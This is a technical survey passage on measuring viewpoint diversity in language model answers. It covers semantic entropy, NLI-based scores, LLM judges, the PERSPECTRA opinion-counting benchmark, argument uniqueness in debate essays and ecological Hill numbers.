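Since wording entropy cannot be negative, viewpoint entropy cannot exceed response entropy. This limit is useful when a model says almost the same thing every time. If response entropy is 0.1 bits, the viewpoints can hardly vary, whereas 50 bits is compatible with any viewpoint entropy from 0 to 50. Response entropy and viewpoint entropy can also move in opposite directions. If further training changed the model in the last row of the table into the one in the row above, its response entropy would double from 3 to 6 bits while its viewpoint entropy fell from 2 to 0.

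In the running example, Sets A and B each contain four different texts. If each text has a probability of 1/4, both sets have a response entropy of 2 bits, which comes entirely from wording in Set A and entirely from position in Set B. An estimate based on counts of exact texts also cannot exceed the logarithm of the sample size, so twenty different answers give 4.32 bits whether the true response entropy is 5 bits or 50. Averaging the surprise of the sampled answers gives a better estimate, but this requires the model's token probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

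The identity fails when an answer's text doesn't determine its position. Suppose a model always replies "The city should act on traffic", and half of its readers take this as support for a ban and half as support for a tax. The response entropy is 0, but the entropy of the readers' labels is 1 bit. Answers that express several views cause a similar problem, unless each combination counts as a separate position.

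In real models, the share of entropy that reflects meaning seems to change with training. Cheng and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned models on sentence completion, mathematics, coding and stories. Fine-tuning generally lowered entropy, by amounts that depended heavily on the task. It also nearly tripled the correlation between entropy per token and the semantic diversity of the texts, once the researchers controlled for length, task and model family. A given token entropy may therefore go with more variety of meaning in a fine-tuned model than in its base model, so comparing the two by token entropy is unsafe. Cheng and colleagues measured semantic diversity with embeddings, not by the positions the texts took.

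It may also matter where in the answer entropy drops. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures a model's "branching factor", which converts the average entropy per token into a number of plausible next steps, and finds that alignment training sharply concentrates probability early in the answer. If an answer opens with its verdict, lower entropy there could mean that the model expresses fewer positions, even if the later sentences still vary. The branching factor alone cannot show whether this happens, because a stock opening such as "Great question" would also lower it.

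### Semantic entropy

One way to remove wording from the total is to group the answers before calculating the entropy. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) groups them by meaning and calls the result semantic entropy. In its example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" 50 percent of the time, "It's Paris" 40 percent and "London" 10 percent. The three texts have an entropy of 1.36 bits. Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits.

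Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, or follows logically from it. A smaller language model, trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither, checks both directions. Its input includes the question with each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a claim. A new answer joins a group if it and a member of that group entail each other, and otherwise starts a new one. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the test was correct in 92.7 percent of cases on one set of factual questions and 95.5 percent on another.

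Semantic entropy is meant to detect errors. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge often gives a different answer each time, so high semantic entropy is a warning sign. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question in 30 combinations of model and task. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, and ordinary response entropy, adjusted for length, scored 0.691. A version that uses only the number of answers in each group performed about as well, so the method also works for models whose probabilities are unavailable. The models are old, but the gap shows that grouping answers by meaning can reveal likely errors that variation in wording would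 hide.

Answers with different meanings can express the same viewpoint. "Ban cars because they pollute" and "Ban cars because they kill pedestrians" take the same position, but neither entails the other, so they count as two meanings. Suppose a model is equally likely to favour a ban or a tax, to give pollution or safety as its reason, and to use either of two phrasings. It has eight equally likely answers, so its response entropy is 3 bits. Its semantic entropy is 2 bits, one for the position and one for the reason, and its viewpoint entropy is 1 bit. As long as answers with the same meaning share a position, semantic entropy is an upper bound on viewpoint entropy, and a tighter one than response entropy.

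Entropy can be high even when the answers don't disagree. In *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, Park and Cho give the example of asking for one way to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. An answer about the brightness of certain stars and one about light bent by gravity fall into separate groups, though both are correct.

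The two-way test also separates answers that differ only in detail. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television company's digital service was launched, some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the test put them in separate groups and the model appeared uncertain. "Ban cars" and "Ban cars because they pollute" would likewise form two groups.

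Grouping answers by meaning is harder when the answers are long because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, two passages can make many claims and agree on only some of them. To check biographies written by GPT-4, they first split the text into 150 claims and generated questions for each one. Two essays in favour of a car ban will almost never entail each other. Unless the essays are also broken down in a similar way, nearly every one would form its own group, and semantic entropy would be little better than a count of different texts.

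A different grouping rule can bring semantic entropy closer to viewpoint entropy. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, instructs a language model to group answers that recommend the same drug, drug class, diagnosis or treatment, even if their explanations differ. It acknowledges that several groupings may be valid, depending on the level of abstraction. Telling the model to group answers by position and ignore the reasons would give viewpoint entropy directly, if it sorts them correctly.

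Some researchers now use semantic entropy to measure diversity rather than error. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports that the correlation between semantic entropy and word-based scores varies between datasets, and argues that this is expected of a measure that tracks ideas instead of wording. That may be right, but the correlations would also vary if the method grouped answers by meaning unreliably, so the argument needs to be checked against human groupings.

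### Sem-Ent

A similarly named score, Sem-Ent, groups answers by embedding instead of entailment. In *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation*, Han, Kim and Chang (2022) embedded the replies in a collection of everyday dialogues and divided them into 20 clusters. They assigned each of a chatbot's replies to one of these clusters and calculated the entropy of the distribution of replies across clusters. The score is highest when the replies are spread evenly over all 20.

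Han and colleagues had people judge which of two sets of replies was more diverse, comparing eight combinations of chatbot and sampling method. Sem-Ent had a correlation of 0.810 with these judgements and distinct-3 had 0.348, but the entropy of three-word sequences, which ignores meaning, reached 0.702. With eight data points, the difference between 0.810 and 0.702 is weak evidence that Sem-Ent's clusters improve the measurement.

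The clusters do not group replies by position. One contains "Tell me", "You're welcome", "Bye" and "What's up?", and another contains both "Yeah. I know" and "Not yet". They seem to collect short stock phrases, whether or not those phrases make the same claim. Sem-Ent was also designed for replies to many different messages, so most answers to a single contested question might fall into one or two of its clusters, even if they disagreed.

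### Conditional surprise

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, avoid grouping altogether. Their idea is that if answers are alike, a language model that has read some of them should find the next one easier to predict. They give a separate base model $\theta$ the prompt *p* and the answers $r_1$ to $r_n$ in sequence, and record the surprise of each answer given the earlier ones:

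$$a_k = -\log_2 \theta(r_k \mid r_1, \dots, r_{k-1},\, p)$$

They divide this by the length of the answer in bytes and average over many random orders. The last value, $a_n$, is the surprise that remains after the model has seen all the other answers. Random characters would score highest on $a_n$ because nothing predicts them, so Khoriaty and colleagues multiply it by a coherence term:

$$D = C \times a_n, \qquad C = 2^{-\bar{h}}$$

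Here $\bar{h}$ is the average surprise per byte when the model reads each answer on its own. Gibberish makes $\bar{h}$ large and *C* small.

Khoriaty and colleagues tested the score, *D*, on Tevet and Berant's human-written sets to see whether it could distinguish sets with varied content from sets with only varied wording. For continuations of a prompt, the best cut-off on *D* classified 84.6 percent of sets correctly, compared with 89.7 percent for an embedding score and 74.6 percent for distinct-n. For replies and story endings, *D* reached 72.4 and 71.7 percent, slightly below distinct-n. It did better than distinct-n on all three tasks in the subset that Tevet and Berant selected to make distinct-n uninformative, so it detects some differences in content that word counts miss. Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results on this benchmark, so these figures may overstate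 its accuracy.

They then applied the score to OLMo-2-7B, an open model with a published version from each stage of training. Each version wrote ten answers to each prompt, and the researchers cut all the answers to a prompt to the same length. The prompts were general instructions from AlpacaEval and open-ended requests from NoveltyBench, a test of how many different answers a model gives.

| Training stage | AlpacaEval (150 prompts) | NoveltyBench (39 prompts) |
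|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 0.281 | 0.303 |

The score falls at every stage, with most of the drop in the first round of fine-tuning. (For the step from fine-tuning to preference training on AlpacaEval, the paper reports a difference as significant but gives a p-value of 1.0, which is probably a mistake because the reported effect is large.) A word-based score and an embedding score showed the same loss of diversity.

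We don't know how much of this loss concerns viewpoints. The remaining surprise reflects wording as well as position, and Khoriaty and colleagues expected fine-tuning to narrow the answers towards the style of a helpful assistant. A shared style makes answers easier to predict from one another even if their positions differ. The prompts were also not chosen to be contested questions.

The measure also responded strongly to form in another of their experiments. They collected short pieces about rain in formats such as haiku, recipe and computer code, and the total remaining surprise rose from 9.3 bits with one format to 77.8 bits with ten. Ten arguments for a car ban, each in a different format, would probably score high too. Set B would probably score low, because a model that has read three of its sentences can predict most of the fourth.

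The result also depends on the scoring model and the number of answers. In a test with artificial sets, a mixture of coherent and incoherent answers scored higher than a set of coherent answers in several formats, although the coherent set was supposed to score higher. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore recommend showing the whole curve of $a_k$, not only the final score.

### Effective entropy

Fu and colleagues address a different fault of ordinary entropy, which is that it rewards varied mistakes. In one of their training runs on mathematics, token entropy rose sharply after step 150 while accuracy levelled off or declined. Their alternative, effective entropy, includes only answers that pass a check of correctness:

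$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_y r(y)\, p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Here *r*(*y*) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fu and colleagues added this quantity to the training objective of two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so that training favoured correct solutions the models rarely produced.

To find out whether the larger model used more methods as a result, they took 441 problems that it solved at least eight times in 32 attempts both with and without the new objective. They compared eight correct solutions per problem from each version, so that a more accurate model wouldn't have more chances to show a new strategy. They then clustered the embeddings of the reasoning, using a threshold based on human judgements of whether two solutions used the same strategy. The average number of strategies per problem was 2.31 without effective entropy and 2.68 with it (95 percent confidence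 interval for the difference, 0.24 to 0.50).

The evidence for more varied strategies comes from this clustering, not from effective entropy, which counts two phrasings of one correct solution as two outcomes. Effective entropy also mixes diversity with accuracy, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. If a model has 16 equally likely correct solutions and never makes a mistake, its effective entropy is 4 bits. If it gives wrong answers half of the time, the value falls to 2.5 bits, although its correct solutions are as varied as before.

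All of these experiments use problems whose answers software can check. A question such as whether to ban cars has no answer key, so someone would have to decide which positions count as valid before calculating the score. Even then, the 64 wordings of a single valid position would give 6 bits.

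## Sorting text into positions

Viewpoint entropy, like any count of positions, requires a rule for when two texts take the same position. In most recent methods, a language model extracts the separate opinions from each answer, and a program compares them in pairs and groups those that match. The researcher also has to choose how detailed the comparison should be, because a rule that ignores small differences produces fewer groups.

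### Extracting single opinions

Each sentence in Sets A and B expresses one opinion, but an ordinary answer might favour the ban, concede that shops could lose customers and propose more buses. Two such answers almost never match as a whole, so *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of opinion diversity in simulations built from language models, uses a language model to list the "atomic" opinions in each response, each making a single point. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, do the same with comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads and require that the claims not overlap.

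The instructions for sorting text into positions determine what the later steps count. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of AI-written comments on proposed US regulations, extracts factual claims, framings and elements of style separately. Its instructions for factual claims exclude opinions, so the number of factual claims does not measure how many positions the comments express.

Extraction seems fairly reliable on well-edited prose. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) extracted one main argument and a list of supporting sub-arguments from each of several thousand opinion essays. One of the researchers checked the results for 30 human-written essays. All 30 main arguments and all 134 sub-arguments matched the text, and no important sub-argument was missing.

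Extraction also means counting opinions instead of answers. If nine short answers each give one opinion in favour of the ban and one long answer lists six objections, the objections make up 40 percent of the opinions but come from 10 percent of the answers. To report how often a model takes a position, researchers have to record which answer each opinion came from, or extract only one main position per answer.

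### Choosing the level of detail

Suppose a model writes each sentence of Set B twice and adds a different reason each time. It might propose banning cars once because of pollution and once because of accidents, and taxing cars once to pay for buses and once to reduce traffic. The number of groups in these eight answers depends on which differences matter.

| What separates two groups | Groups | Count |
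|---|---|---|
| For or against the ban | Ban; no ban (the four answers about a tax or a vote fit neither) | 2 |
| The proposed policy | Ban; no ban; tax; vote | 4 |
| The policy and the reason | Each answer alone | 8 |

The most natural count of viewpoints here is four, because the pollution answer and the accident answer support the same policy. The count of eight is better described as a count of arguments. It is useful for checking whether a model offers a range of reasons, but it would make a model that always favours the ban for different reasons look diverse.

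Reasons alone are a poor basis for grouping, since the same reason can support opposite positions. Kim and colleagues compared essays on opposite sides of 26 yes-or-no debates. On average, 12.7 percent of the sub-arguments in a model's essay closely matched one in an opposing essay by a model, compared with 6.5 percent for essays by people.

Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, make the weight of reasons an explicit setting. They treat an argument as a set of premises and a conclusion, and define the similarity of two arguments as:

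$$\text{similarity} = \sigma \times \text{premise overlap} + (1-\sigma) \times \text{conclusion overlap}$$

Premise overlap is the number of premises two arguments share divided by the total number of distinct premises in the two arguments. Conclusion overlap is the same ratio for the logical consequences of their conclusions. The setting σ lies between 0 and 1. Two answers that favour the ban for unrelated reasons have a premise overlap of 0 and a conclusion overlap of 1. Their similarity is 0.8 if σ is 0.2, and 0.2 if σ is 0.8. A program that merges arguments with a similarity above 0.5 would group these answers together in the first case but not the second.

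The formula handles conclusions that partly overlap, though its values can look odd. "Ban cars" has one consequence in this scheme. "Ban cars and add buses" has four (ban cars, add buses, do at least one of these, do both), so the overlap is 1/4, which seems low for two answers that both include the ban. Heldring and Torres tested their method on classifying arguments, where it outperformed most standard embeddings, but they did not test it on counting positions.

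### Contradiction as a sign of disagreement

The two-way test behind semantic entropy relies on natural language inference, in which a model labels an ordered pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction (they cannot both be true) or neutral. Semantic entropy uses only the first label. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, use all three. They compare every pair of responses in both directions, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) labels for *n* responses, and add 1 for a contradiction, 0 for a neutral label and −1 for an entailment:

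$$\text{NLI diversity} = \text{contradictions} - \text{entailments}$$

Stasaski and Hearst also tried a version of the score that adds 1 for neutral pairs, since it was unclear whether those should count as diverse. They tested both versions on the Reddit replies from Tevet and Berant's content test, where sets vary either in content or only in wording. The original score had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the type of set, while the new version had only 0.24, which was lower than distinct-n. In the temperature test, where mostly the wording varies, the new version did better, with 0.72 compared to 0.58 for the original.

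Stasaski and Hearst suggest that neutral labels may capture differences in wording. That makes sense, because a rewording often adds or drops some detail. For example, "Sorry, but I don't agree" and "I think you are wrong about that" come from a set with little variety of content, but the second does not strictly follow from the first, because someone who doesn't agree may be undecided.

They also correlated the number of each label with people's diversity ratings for the same sets. The correlation was 0.46 for contradictions and −0.08 for neutral labels, so contradictions were clearly the more useful sign of diversity. The number of entailments had the strongest correlation, at −0.65, which means that a lack of repetition indicated diversity better than contradiction did in these conversations. Weighting each label by the model's confidence raised the score's correlation with the type of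 set from 0.59 to 0.62, almost as high as that of human ratings (0.63), although the confidence intervals overlap.

The score separates the two sets in the running example. If a classifier recognises every paraphrase in Set A, all 12 labels are entailments and the score is −12. In Set B, only "ban" and "not ban" clearly contradict each other. If the other pairs are neutral, the score is 2.

However, a set with fewer positions can have a higher score. Two answers for the ban and two against it produce eight contradictions and four entailments, for a score of 4. Set B has twice as many positions but a lower score. Contradictions raise the score, and many policy proposals differ without contradicting each other.

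### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can apply a rule that the researcher writes in ordinary words. Kim and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label each pair of arguments from the same debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. They instructed the model to label two arguments as different if they share a broad goal but propose different central mechanisms, as with the ban and the tax.

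Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand. The judge model chose the same label as one of them in 69 percent of cases and as the other in 63 percent. After the researchers merged the first two labels into "substantial overlap" and the rest into "no substantial overlap", the judge agreed with each person in 93 percent of cases, and the two people agreed with each other in 90 percent. The judge and the two people therefore agreed more often on whether two arguments substantially overlapped than on the exact degree of overlap.

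Comparing every pair quickly becomes expensive. For the sub-arguments of 30 debates, it took 294,765 judgements and cost about $300. *DOCKET* instead uses a language model to sort a list. In one example, it sorted 80 framings from real comments, which form 3,160 pairs, into 13 groups. But the result doesn't record which opinions matched, so errors are harder to trace.

Pairwise labels still have to be turned into groups, and the result depends on the grouping rule when two opinions match a third but not each other. Suppose a judge matches "ban all cars" with "ban all cars except delivery vans", and matches that with "ban all cars except delivery vans and residents' cars", but finds the first and last too different. The three opinions form one position if a chain of matches is enough to make a group. They form two if every pair in a group has to match, and the middle opinion could then belong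 to either. In practice, when Gemini labelled A and B equivalent, and B and C equivalent, it labelled A and C equivalent in only 67.3 percent of cases, though it never labelled them different. Kim and colleagues group opinions by chains of matches, which can merge opinions that do not match directly.

Different judges may also sort the same text differently. *When Models Disagree* (2026) collects four model votes on the theme of each public comment in a policy consultation. If the votes name three or four different themes, it treats the comment as making several arguments that no single theme covers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compares 13 models with three human coders per text, supports the idea that some disagreement comes from the texts. In studies with relatively reliable coding, the models' average agreement with one coder was about 0.89 when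 the other two coders agreed and 0.66 when those two disagreed.

Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting disagreement between judges as a separate result, and warn that model judges' own values can affect their decisions. Researchers counting positions could therefore run several judges and report the range of their counts. Human checks are also still necessary. Conference reviewers asked Mundada and colleagues to test whether their program matched opinions reliably, and the researchers replied that they had done so and that their findings held.

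A check on sorting text into positions has to test whether the sentences in a cluster take the same position. In the intruder test by Majer and colleagues, the prompt described the four sentences from one cluster as sharing "a common theme or aspect", so a cluster could pass even if its sentences took opposite positions.

### Counting the criteria behind opinions

An older method counts the considerations used to support opinions. Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, asked models to agree or disagree with a statement, explain why and name the criteria that mattered, such as "productivity" or "family". GPT-4 then grouped criteria with similar meanings, such as "joy" and "happiness", and the number of groups measured diversity. Two annotators inspected 1,159 groups and judged on average that 81 percent of them contained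 words with similar meanings.

Crowdworkers' opinions on 67 claims from a Reddit debating forum contained an average of 10.6 groups of criteria for agreeing and 11.0 for disagreeing, compared with 7.9 and 8.3 for GPT-4. A single person usually produced fewer groups than GPT-4, but two or more people together tended to match or exceed it.

These numbers are hard to interpret as counts of viewpoints. GPT-4 gave three criteria for its opinion that hard work "increases productivity and pushes one towards success and achieving their goals", so that one opinion could add three groups. When Hayati and colleagues applied the method to story continuations, one story reached 47 groups although the model wrote at most 20 continuations. The comparison with people is further weakened because GPT-4 stated its own criteria directly but had to infer those in people's opinions. Criteria do show which values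 a model's answers invoke, and counting them separately for each side prevents opposite positions from merging.

### PERSPECTRA

To test whether a model can count opinions, researchers need texts that express a known number of opinions. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) built such texts from Kialo, a debating site where users post short arguments for and against a claim, and Reddit, which supplied informal language. They took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, 373 for and 389 against. For each topic, they collected up to 2,000 Reddit comments and used embeddings to find the five closest to each opinion. GPT-4o then expanded each opinion five times, once in the style of each comment, which produced 3,810 texts of about 100 words each.

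In a check of 100 expansions, faithfulness to the original opinion averaged 4.92 out of 5. The Reddit comments averaged only 3.31 for relevance to the topic, but GPT-4o mostly ignored the irrelevant ones.

The counting task joins several expansions on one topic into a passage. Some expansions come from the same opinion, and these may be apart in the passage. The model must say how many distinct opinions the passage contains, and the correct answer is the number of different Kialo opinions the expansions came from. Nie and colleagues tested both twelve models and people on 500 passages. The table gives selected results, where average error is the average distance from the correct number.

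| Counter | Exactly right | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44.0% | 1.01 |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 1.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 3.17 |

People gave the exact number more often than any model, but their average error was slightly larger than that of QwQ-32B and GPT-4o mini. Nie and colleagues' claim that human performance exceeds every model "by a clear margin" is therefore true only of exact counts. Even people gave the exact number less than half of the time, so the task itself may be unclear.

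One likely reason is that the prompt and the answer key define opinions at different levels of detail. The prompt defines an opinion as "a unique core stance", whereas the answer key counts Kialo arguments, which are mostly reasons for or against a claim. On whether trophy hunting should be illegal, the key lists "helps conservation efforts" and "benefits local communities" as separate opinions. A reader who takes "core stance" literally could reasonably count both as one defence of hunting.

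On the 47 passages that all twelve models got wrong, 71.5 percent of the 564 answers were too high, 24.6 percent were too low and the rest were invalid. Nie and colleagues call the answers that were too high over-splitting, and think that models mistake differences in wording or style for differences of opinion. These percentages cover only the hardest passages, so over-splitting may be more or less common among errors in general.

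The example passage contains eight texts about school and mental health, based on four opinions. Four of the texts argue that pressure to conform harms students. One of these also describes a girl who moved to online school after being bullied, and bullying is the subject of another of the four opinions. GPT-4o added such details when it imitated the Reddit comments. A model that counts these details as extra opinions is wrong according to the answer key, but it is not always responding only to wording.

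A second task supports the view that coarse distinctions are easier. Given one expansion and a list of all the opinions on its topic, GPT-4o picked the correct opinion in 74.8 percent of cases and an opinion on the correct side of the debate in 81.2 percent. For a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 66.0 and 89.4 percent. In a third task, models had to decide whether most of the opinions in a passage were for or against a claim. Of the 34 passages that every model got wrong, 20 contained texts that conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other.

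The twelve models tested on the counting task are far behind those of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. Nobody seems to have published results for newer models. Gemini 3 Flash's 93 percent agreement with people on pairs of arguments is more encouraging, but judging one pair under detailed instructions is probably easier than counting the opinions in a long passage in a single step.

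### Arguments in public-debate essays

Kim and colleagues used their judge to compare how much people and models repeat one another. They took 1,039 essays from 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 longer ones from 61 *Boston Review* forums. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 write essays on the same questions.

Their main measure, the unique rate, avoids grouping. It is the expected share of arguments that match no other argument in a random sample of *m* from the same group. If an argument matches *d* of the *k* other arguments in its group, its chance of being unique in a sample that includes it is:

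$$\binom{k-d}{m-1} \Big/ \binom{k}{m-1}$$

The unique rate is the chance that an argument is unique in a sample, averaged over all the arguments in the group. For example, an argument that matches two of nine others has a 28 percent chance of being unique in a sample of five (35/126).

In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3 percent of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models' when each model saw only the question. In the debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping essential hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers took that position. The percentages probably exaggerate the difference, because each model contributed one representative argument per debate, which leaves out its rarer ones.

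Kim and colleagues compared sub-arguments in 16 of the debates in which at least three people and all five models made the same main argument. They repeated the analysis on 16 *Boston Review* forums, where the people's most common main argument could differ from the models'. The table shows the unique rate of sub-arguments under a loose rule, which counts strong overlap as a match, and a strict rule, which counts only equivalent sub-arguments.

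| Essays and rule | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, loose | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| *New York Times*, strict | 94.9% | 60.6% |
| *Boston Review*, loose | 42.2% | 16.3% |
| *Boston Review*, strict | 89.8% | 56.8% |

The rates depend heavily on the level of detail. Fewer than one in ten of the models' sub-arguments in the *New York Times* debates are unique under the loose rule, but most are under the strict rule. Under both rules, people's sub-arguments are more varied than the models', by 26 to 34 percentage points.

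The researchers also used the chain rule to group the *New York Times* sub-arguments, joining only equivalent ones. Of people's sub-arguments, 85.5 percent were each alone in a group, compared with 46.6 percent of the models'. Another 46.3 percent of the models' sub-arguments were in groups made up mostly or entirely of sub-arguments from models. People more often cited a particular case, such as the damage from Hurricane Sandy, and models more often appealed to general principles or unnamed research.

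Asking a model for essays that differed as much as possible raised the unique rate of sub-arguments from 9.1 to 22.9 percent under the loose rule. Giving it the main argument, background and tone of a different human writer each time raised the rate to 18.4 percent. The *New York Times* essays in this comparison share a main argument, so the remaining gap between models and people is more about the reasons they give than the positions they take. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because people checked the judge's matches only for main arguments. Model essays resemble one another in style, which might make the judge more likely to match their sub-arguments, but nobody has tested this.

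## Richness, evenness and the effective number of positions

Sorting a model's answers gives a list of positions and the share of answers that take each one. Suppose model P takes four positions, each in 25 percent of its answers. Model Q takes eight, one in 79 percent of its answers and the other seven in 3 percent each. Q takes twice as many positions as P, but about four in five people who ask Q the question once will get the same position. Which model is more diverse depends on how much the rare positions count. Ecologists argued for decades about the same problem when measuring the diversity of species.

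### The complaint that diversity had no meaning

By 1970, ecologists had many diversity indices. Some ecologists used "species diversity" to mean the number of species, and others used it to mean a mixture of that number and evenness. Hurlbert (1971) concluded in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* that the term conveyed "no information other than 'something to do with community structure'" and proposed abandoning it.

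His main argument was that an index combining richness and evenness must give each a weight, and there was no objective way to choose the weights because nobody had defined diversity apart from the indices themselves. He also objected to Shannon entropy, which ecologists had borrowed from information theory without explaining what a number of "bits per individual" meant for the animals and plants concerned.

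Diversity indices can disagree, as when richness ranks Q above P but entropy ranks P (2 bits) above Q (1.33 bits). Hurlbert tried to show this with two communities that he said two indices rank in opposite orders, but his example contains an arithmetic error. With his formulas, both indices rank the same community first.

Hurlbert wanted ecologists to report quantities with a direct interpretation instead. One is the probability that two randomly drawn individuals belong to different species, which is $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of species *i*. For answers, this becomes the probability that two answers to the same question take different positions. It is 75 percent for P and 37 percent for Q.

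Another measure is the expected number of species in a sample of *n* individuals. For independent answers from a model, this is $\sum_i [1-(1-p_i)^n]$. Ten answers from P contain 3.8 positions on average, and ten from Q contain 2.8. With a hundred answers from each, the averages are 4.0 for P and 7.7 for Q. A user who asks a few times will therefore see more positions from P, even though a researcher who collects a large sample will find more from Q.

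### Hill numbers

Two years after Hurlbert's paper, M. O. Hill published *Diversity and Evenness: A Unifying Notation and Its Consequences* (1973), which put richness, Shannon entropy and Simpson's index (the sum of squared shares) into a single family. Its members, now known as Hill numbers, all come from one formula:

$${}^{q}D = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The higher the order *q*, the less rare positions count. At order 0, each share is raised to the power of 0, which gives 1, so the sum is the number of positions. At order 2, the formula becomes $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, or 1 divided by the probability that two random answers take the same position. For Q, the sum is 0.79² + 7 × 0.03² = 0.6304, so the effective number of positions is 1/0.6304, or about 1.6.

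Order 1 needs more care, because the exponent would be 1/0. As *q* gets closer to 1, however, the result approaches a definite value:

$${}^{1}D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

At *q* = 1, the score is *e* raised to the power of the Shannon entropy in nats, or equivalently 2 raised to the power of the entropy in bits. Q has an entropy of 0.92 nats, so its score is 2.5. As *q* grows without limit, the score approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

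| Order | Result of the formula | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of positions | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | Exponential of the entropy | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 / probability that two answers agree | 4 | 1.6 |
| Infinity | 1 / largest share | 4 | 1.3 |

Each result is an effective number of positions. At order 1, Q scores 2.5, so it is more diverse than a model with two equally common positions and less diverse than a model with three. P scores 4 at every order because its four positions are equally common.

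Q's score falls so quickly because the dominant position supplies only 20 percent of the entropy at order 1 but 99 percent of the sum at order 2, where the other seven have almost no influence.

Researchers have begun to apply these numbers to language models. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) groups the claims in models' answers by meaning and calculates the order-1 number for each topic, because that order balances frequent and rare claims. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that asked chatbots to name countries or continents and calculated the numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2. Newer chatbots were not necessarily more diverse. Countries suit the method because it is usually obvious whether two answers name the same one. It can be harder to tell whether two answers take the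 same position, and sorting them incorrectly can make the shares inaccurate.

### Why entropy needs converting

Ecologists kept reporting raw entropy as "diversity" after Hill published his formula. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, argued that they were confusing an index with the thing it indicates. A sphere's radius is a good index of its volume, but an engineer who used the radius in place of the volume would get dangerously wrong results.

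Jost starts from communities in which every species is equally common. It seems natural to call a community of sixteen such species twice as diverse as a community of eight. Their entropies are 4 bits and 3 bits, so entropy rises by only a third. To convert any index into an effective number, Jost works out what value the index would have for *D* equally common species, sets this equal to the observed value and solves for *D*. With *D* equal species, the probability that two individuals differ is 1 − 1/*D*. If the observed probability is *x*, then:

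$$1-\frac{1}{D}=x \quad\Rightarrow\quad D=\frac{1}{1-x}$$

Q's probability of 0.3696 converts to an effective number of 1.6, the same as the order-2 Hill number. Indices built on the same sum of squares therefore all convert to the same effective number.

The main reason for the conversion is what Jost calls the doubling property, which he credits to Hill. Suppose a biologist divides every species into two equal groups, such as males and females, and counts each group as a species. There are now twice as many categories with the same relative frequencies, so the diversity should double. Hill numbers double at every order, whatever the frequencies. If each of Q's positions split into two equally common ones, its scores at orders 0, 1 and 2 would rise from 8, 2.5 and 1.6 to 16, 5.0 and 3.2, but its entropy would rise by only 1 bit, from 1.33 to 2.33. If P's positions split the same way, the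 probability that two of its answers differ would rise only from 0.75 to 0.875.

The difference matters most when researchers compare ratios. Jost imagines two bird communities, each with 50 equally common species and none in common. Dividing the average diversity of a community by that of the pooled birds should give 0.5, since each community contains half of the pooled species. Richness gives 0.5, but raw entropy gives 0.85, and the probability that two birds belong to different species gives 0.99, which wrongly suggests that the communities are nearly identical. After conversion to effective numbers of species, all three measures give 0.5. Jost found the same problem in real data on butterflies from the canopy and understory of a South American forest. The raw probabilities suggested 95 percent similarity, while the effective numbers suggested 59 percent, close to the minimum of 50 percent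 for completely different communities.

Hill numbers also have a mathematical justification. They are the only diversity measures that satisfy the replication principle (the general form of the doubling property) and five further conditions. *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity* (2026), a genetics paper about how many gene variants influence a trait, cites Leinster for this result.

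This argument is strong for anyone who wants diversity to behave like a count, but Newman and Peres-Neto point out in *From metrics to meaning* that wanting this is itself a choice of values. Hurlbert noted that with 10 equally common species, two random individuals belong to different species 90 percent of the time, and with 100 species, 99 percent of the time. Even a large increase in richness may therefore change little for an animal that meets others at random, or for a person who reads two answers from a model. The probability of disagreement describes that person's experience, while the effective number describes how many positions the model has available.

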